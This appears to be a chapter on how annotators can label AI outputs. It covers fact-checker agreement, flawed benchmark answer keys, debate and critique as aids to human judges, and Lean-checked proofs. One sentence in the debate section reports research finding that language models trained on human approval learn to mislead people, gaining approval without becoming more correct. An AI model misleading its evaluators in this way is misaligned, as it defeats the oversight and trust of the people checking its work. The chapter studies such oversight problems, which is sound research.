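Researchers can avoid the selection problem by giving several fact-checkers the same material. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three experienced freelancers to check 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles from a pool its software had selected for being widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about politics or health. Each fact-checker read the full article, researched its central claim and labelled it "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure". They also rated its accuracy on several seven-point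 scales.

All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42%, and all three differed on 9%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.38. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62, and it was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The fact-checkers first assessed 20 articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and the team discussed large disagreements with them. These were reasoned differences rather than slips or misunderstandings. A separate group of four professional journalists rated the same articles with an average correlation of 0.67.

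The lower agreement fits the idea that organisations' shared claims are unusually clear, but doesn't prove it, because the freelancers also worked without editors and had less time than many organisations spend. They also had to decide which claim in an article was central, and two people who chose different claims could both be right. Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers, who judged marked sections of medical answers, still disagreed on a third of them.

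Allen and colleagues then compared the fact-checkers with 1,128 crowdworkers, who judged each article from its headline and opening sentence without doing any research. Individual crowdworkers often misjudged articles, so the team averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When the crowdworkers also saw the publisher's name, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three fact-checkers. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66, higher than the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. Ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

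This comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than one fact-checker's rating. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other, that person's ratings would correlate with their average at about:

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

By this standard, even the crowd of 22 does somewhat worse than another professional. The result is still striking, given that people spent only about 36 seconds on each article. They rated the plausibility of a whole headline, so the result does not show that crowds can find errors inside a text.

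The crowd also did better where the fact-checkers agreed. In a simulation, crowds of 26 predicted whether most fact-checkers would call an article true with 83% accuracy if the fact-checkers were unanimous on every article and 74% if they were unanimous on none. Allen and colleagues therefore warn against treating a single fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training software.

### Claims less than a day old

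Arya and colleagues applied a similar test to a current AI system. Their system, RealTiCheck, uses language models and web search to collect news reports about a claim and decide whether they support it. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers checked 174 claims that had appeared within the previous 24 hours. The system had to match their verdicts using the evidence available at the time.

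RealTiCheck combines its evidence with an adjustable threshold. With the threshold at 25%, its F1 score was 0.83 on supported claims and 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous. Raising the threshold to 75% made the system less likely to label a claim as supported, and its precision on supported claims was 0.88.

The higher score on unanimous claims could reflect more reliable labels, easier claims or both. The scores alone are not enough to separate these effects, but researchers could wait until better evidence appears and have new fact-checkers settle the disputed claims. If the system's score on those claims then rose to about 0.87, faulty labels would explain most of the gap.

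Waiting would also show how many of the unanimous verdicts hold up. In the first hours after a claim appears, the fact-checkers may all rely on the same early report, so a unanimous label can still be wrong. The DMX rumour moved from "Unproven" to "False" in three days. Fast-moving claims therefore need a recorded reference time, like the one Niwa and colleagues attached to each label.

### From political claims to AI answers

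The agreement rates above do not apply directly to AI output. Fact-checkers choose claims because someone doubts them, and politicians sometimes word statements to be ambiguous. Most claims in a chatbot's answer are mundane, such as the year a bridge opened or the capital of a country. Suppose an answer contains 90 mundane claims and ten contested ones. If two fact-checkers agree on 99% of the mundane claims and 63% of the contested ones, the rate for pairs of fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' study, their overall agreement would be about 95%, but they would still disagree on more than a third of the contested claims.

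Average agreement over all claims would therefore hide disagreement on the difficult ones. Researchers could report agreement separately for contested claims, or at least for claims that one annotator has marked as wrong. They also need to record which claim each annotator judged, when, and against which definition of an error, since differences in all three produced apparent disagreement between Snopes and PolitiFact.

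Published fact-checks are also a poor source of gold labels for everyday answers. Fact-checking organisations are unlikely to publish a verdict on a bridge's opening date, and a test built from published verdicts contains a far higher share of false claims than a typical answer. If 8% of the claims were true, a model could score 92% by rejecting all of them.

None of these studies measured how well professional fact-checkers notice the doubtful claims in a long AI answer.

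## What can be labelled when an output exceeds the annotator's knowledge

A fact-checker who doesn't know the answer can usually find a document or telephone someone who does. For some AI outputs that is very expensive, and for a few it is impossible. What an annotator can still label depends on where the knowledge is:

- A few people may already have it. A chemist who works on a certain reaction knows what it produces, and most other chemists don't.
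- It may exist only in pieces. No paper lists every failed trial of a drug, but someone who read all the trials could make the list.
- Nobody may have had it before the model wrote its output, as with a new proof or a new idea for a treatment.

### Answers that only specialists know

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured how much better specialists do than other educated people on *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field wrote the questions. Two other specialists in the same field then answered each question and commented on it, and the writer could revise it after the first review. Finally, three skilled non-experts with similar qualifications in other fields tried it. They could use the whole web except AI assistants, and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

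The specialists chose the official answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Half an hour of searching therefore did little to make up for a lack of training in the subject, and labels from these non-experts would have been little better than guesses, however careful they were.

The specialists' answers matched the official ones 65% of the time, so some of the official answers may also be wrong. After answering, the specialists saw the writer's answer and explanation, and some recognised that they had made a clear mistake. Agreement rises to 74% when those cases are discounted. The remaining 26% combines wrong official answers, ambiguous questions and mistakes that the specialists did not recognise.

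For GPQA Diamond, the most reliable part of the collection, the team mainly kept questions that both specialists had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Requiring both specialists to agree with the question's writer filters out most wrong official answers. Suppose that 10% of the official answers are wrong, and that each specialist independently chooses the official answer 70% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Both specialists would then choose a right official answer on 44.1% of all questions (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7) and a wrong one on 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so only about one in 440 of the remaining answers would be wrong. The real share is probably higher, since specialists who learned from the same textbooks can share a misconception.

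Leading models now do so well on these questions that Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September, calling it saturated. Fewer people can check the answers to harder questions.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, to be harder than existing tests. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The makers tested each question on leading AI models, kept only the questions the models failed, and then had specialists review them in two stages (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

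In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its agent Crow compared the official answers and the reasoning behind them with published research, and independent specialists also assessed them. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

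FutureHouse disputed a question that asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A contributor could reply that it belongs to the noble gas group in the periodic table. More facts about oganesson will not settle what "noble gas" means in the question.

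Phan and colleagues responded by checking the exam's biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and revising their paper. They put expert disagreement on these questions at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. The counting rule therefore probably explains more than half of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Even the lower figure means almost one official answer in five was in doubt.

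The way the makers selected questions probably contributed to the errors. A model that answers correctly will appear to fail if the official answer is wrong, so a rule that keeps only the questions models fail also keeps nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 with a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. Filtering alone therefore raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%. GPQA Diamond also favoured questions that people failed, but it required two specialists to confirm the answer.

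In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the worked solution. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times, which showed where they consistently differed from the official answer. A second group of experts decided what to do with the question. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections.

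| Outcome | Questions | Share of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected, then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left as uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% includes questions where only the worked solution needed correcting, so it is not the share of wrong answers. The reviewers could also settle more answers in some fields than in others. Among the mathematics questions they had not accepted unchanged, they judged 60% of the official answers right and 37% wrong, leaving about 3% undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30%, and most of the rest stayed uncertain. This is partly because the team attempted corrections only in fields where it expected to be able to verify the result. But physics was one of those fields, so physics answers also seem to have been harder to settle.

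One correction concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target should accept if the same model plays both roles. The official answer was "less than 1", because the two roles use different routines on the chip, which round slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the method's mathematics. An engineer who had run the test could still defend the original answer, though adding "in theory" to the question would have ended the dispute.

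The researchers work at Alibaba, and they tested its Qwen models, among others, on the revised exam. The corrections did not obviously favour Qwen, since the scores of all the tested models rose, but a laboratory whose models compete on a test is still a poor choice to be the only editor of the answer key.

By October 2026 the original makers had issued a smaller set, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) calls the set "refined" but does not explain how the makers chose or corrected the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in its tests, with 68% overall, 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. GPT-6 Astra also scored 78% on reasoning, but only 50% on knowledge. Obscure facts may be harder for models than reasoning, or the official answers to the knowledge questions may contain more mistakes. The scores alone are not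 enough to tell these explanations apart, and a blind review of the questions that every leading model fails would be a good start.

### Knowledge scattered over many sources

Hiring the right specialist helps less when the evidence is spread across many sources, because no specialist has read everything. Suppose an AI agent writes in a research report that no trial of a certain drug has included patients over 80. An annotator can label the claim wrong after finding one such trial, but to label it right they would have to know that none exists, even in places the search did not reach.

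An unsuccessful search for contradicting evidence supports a claim more strongly when the search had more chances to succeed. If a search finds 80% of the relevant trials and only one trial contradicts the claim, the annotator has a 20% chance of missing it. If three trials contradict the claim and the search finds each independently, the chance of missing all three is 0.8%. After finding nothing, annotators can therefore be fairly confident about broad claims that would have many counterexamples if false, but much less confident about claims that a single obscure paper could overturn.

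Checking the report's own citations is not enough. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen, and that a conclusion drawn from several papers may have no citation at all. This may help explain why the specialists in their DeepFact study missed so many planted errors when they worked alone.

A narrower claim is easier to label. "None of the 46 trials in this registry on 1 March enrolled anyone over 80" has a fixed set of sources and a date, so two annotators can check every source and compare results. They can then label the original claim "no counterexample found" and describe their search. This label is weaker than "true", but a later reader can test it by searching elsewhere.

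### Debate and critique as help for the judge

People can sometimes choose correctly between two answers that they could not have produced themselves, if someone shows them the relevant evidence. Researchers have tested whether AI models can bring out this evidence by arguing with each other.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created an artificial gap in knowledge by letting two language models, but not the judge, read the long story each question was about. Over several rounds, one model argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The models could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When language models acted as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

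The team also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate worked better, probably because the judge heard an objection to the wrong answer. The large improvement over unaided judges is less surprising, since the judges started with no access to the story and the debaters supplied genuine extracts. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) reported an earlier experiment in which people who read arguments for and against an answer were no more accurate than people who read none.

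It matters whether the judge lacks information or lacks ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, compared the two situations using weaker language models, not people, as judges. On questions about a text that the judge could not see, debate led to more correct answers than letting the judge answer alone. On mathematics, programming and logic problems, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant argued for.

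These results suggest that debate conveys evidence well but is less dependable at making up for a judge's lack of understanding. A judge can recognise that a quotation answers the question, but may not be able to tell which of two plausible steps in a proof is invalid. If so, debate will help most when the relevant facts are scattered but each is easy to understand once found.

Judges also bring their own beliefs to real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People who followed a debate between two AI advisers were up to about ten percentage points more accurate than people who heard from one adviser. However, the researchers already had accepted answers on these topics to score people against.

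Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Confirmation Bias*. Their participants knew that a model was usually but not always right, as do most people who check AI output today. The kinds of help they tested gave no overall advantage, though showing arguments for both answers helped in one experiment when the model was wrong. In another experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, including when the answers were incorrect.

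Critique is a simpler form of help, in which a model lists possible faults and the annotator decides which are real. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's later CriticGPT did the same for code. A critique shows the annotator where to look, so it should work well when the fault is easy to recognise. If the annotator cannot tell whether a criticism is valid, the critique only gives them another claim they cannot label.

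The DeepFact specialists' labels improved when they audited the arguments of AI checkers, but these specialists could read the disputed papers themselves. None of these experiments shows that arguments alone enable people to label claims in a field they do not understand.

The same weakness affects models that learn from human labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

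### Why checking can be easier than finding

An annotator can sometimes label an answer that no person knew before, because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A person would need 23 divisions to find the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order. If someone proposes 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it. The person checking does not need to trust the proposer or know how they found the numbers.

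A mathematical result from July 2026 is similar. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It states that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is a constant other than zero, then the map is reversible, so it never sends two different inputs to the same output. To refute the conjecture, someone has to produce a single map that meets the condition but sends two different inputs to the same output.

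Levent Alpöge announced such a map in three variables, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, the results are −1/4, 0 and 0. Now take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the three results are:

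1. (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
2. −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
3. 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs give the same output, so the map is not reversible. The remaining step is to calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. This takes longer by hand, but it is routine algebra.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find the example by brute force, because 1,299 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant of a map like this to be constant, and a typical map of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The post also explains geometrically why the map works, but nobody needed that explanation to label the conjecture false in three dimensions.

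Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the calculation with the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*), and others published a check in Lean, a different proof checker, the same day. A blind spot shared by annotators is hardly a concern here, because anyone with school algebra and some patience can repeat the work.

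This advantage depends on the form of the claim. A single counterexample can refute a statement about all maps, but confirming the statement takes a proof, which may run to hundreds of pages. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when Tao wrote, and if a model merely asserted that it holds there, an annotator would have nothing to calculate.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean removes much of the work of reading a long proof. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, rejecting the proof if any step fails. No annotator has to judge the steps, so tiredness, persuasive wording and lack of specialist knowledge cannot affect that part of the verdict.

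People still have to judge whether the formal theorem means the same as its informal version. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a deliberately faulty example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, because Lean checks proofs and does not check whether a statement matches what its writer intended.

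That mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it may have a valid proof. This happened with OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's system produced a Lean proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and five outside experts reviewed it. In an early statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one.

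They completed the review in November. In their later statement, Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers do not test.

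Comparing statements can be a small task or a very large one. The Xena post discusses an AI-generated Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of code. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. This reasoning does not rule out a definition that lets too many groups into the list, because that mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

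A Lean file may also prove something other than a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code does not state the main theorem in around 38 of these (13%). One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. An annotator who labelled every paper with Lean code "machine-checked" would have applied the label to dozens of main theorems that the code does not prove.

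Somebody also has to run the check. The Xena post reports that Anthropic asked its author to look at the company's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a bug in the part that decides whether proofs are valid. Running a proof through a second, independently written checker reduces the risk from such bugs, much as a second annotator reduces the risk of labelling errors.

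Judging whether a formal statement matches an informal theorem is a faithfulness task, with the informal theorem as the source document. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an online collection, supports this task by showing statements from research papers beside their Lean versions, with a warning that people still need to check that they agree. Two specialists could each write the formal statement without seeing the other's, and Lean could then check a proof that the two are equivalent. If they are not equivalent, the difference is worth examining before anyone relies on the label. Two people with the same misunderstanding would still produce matching statements, so they should also test whether the definitions give the right results in well-known cases.

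### Claims that have to wait for an experiment

Suppose a model proposes that an existing blood pressure drug slows a rare muscle disease. No calculation can confirm this, and no published study has tested it. Specialists can judge whether the idea is plausible, but plausible treatments often fail in trials. If the only labels are "true" and "false", annotators will in effect record how plausible the proposal sounds, and later users will read that guess as a fact.

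An experiment can eventually supply a better label, but the label is seldom certain. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals of this kind, 100 describe a treatment that works. A trial detects a working treatment 80% of the time and wrongly reports a benefit for 5% of the others. It would give positive results for 80 treatments that work and 45 that don't, so 64% of the positive results would be correct. A second independent trial of those 125 treatments would be positive for 64 that work and about two that don't, so 97% of its positive results would be correct. A Lean proof doesn't need to be checked repeatedly, because running it again gives the same result.

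The wait for a label varies greatly. A forecast of tomorrow's weather can be labelled tomorrow, a prediction about how two molecules bind may take weeks to test in a laboratory, and a claim about ten-year survival takes at least ten years. A benchmark that included only the quick cases would overrepresent predictions that are easy to test, and a model's accuracy may differ on the rest.

Annotators can still label much of the output before the experiment. They can check whether the cited studies exist and contain what the model attributes to them, whether the dose calculation is right, and whether the proposed mechanism contradicts established findings. They can also record whether the proposal is specific enough for an experiment to refute it. For example, a trial could refute "slows the loss of muscle strength by a third within a year", but almost any trial result would be compatible with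 "may benefit some patients".

The central claim needs a label such as "not yet known", with a date and a note of what evidence would settle it. Zhai and colleagues similarly recorded the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist needed for each of the 689 exam questions they could not resolve. For the muscle disease, the note would include the trial, the outcome to measure and the size of effect that would count as success. Researchers should write the note before the results arrive, because a vague prediction is much easier to call correct afterwards.
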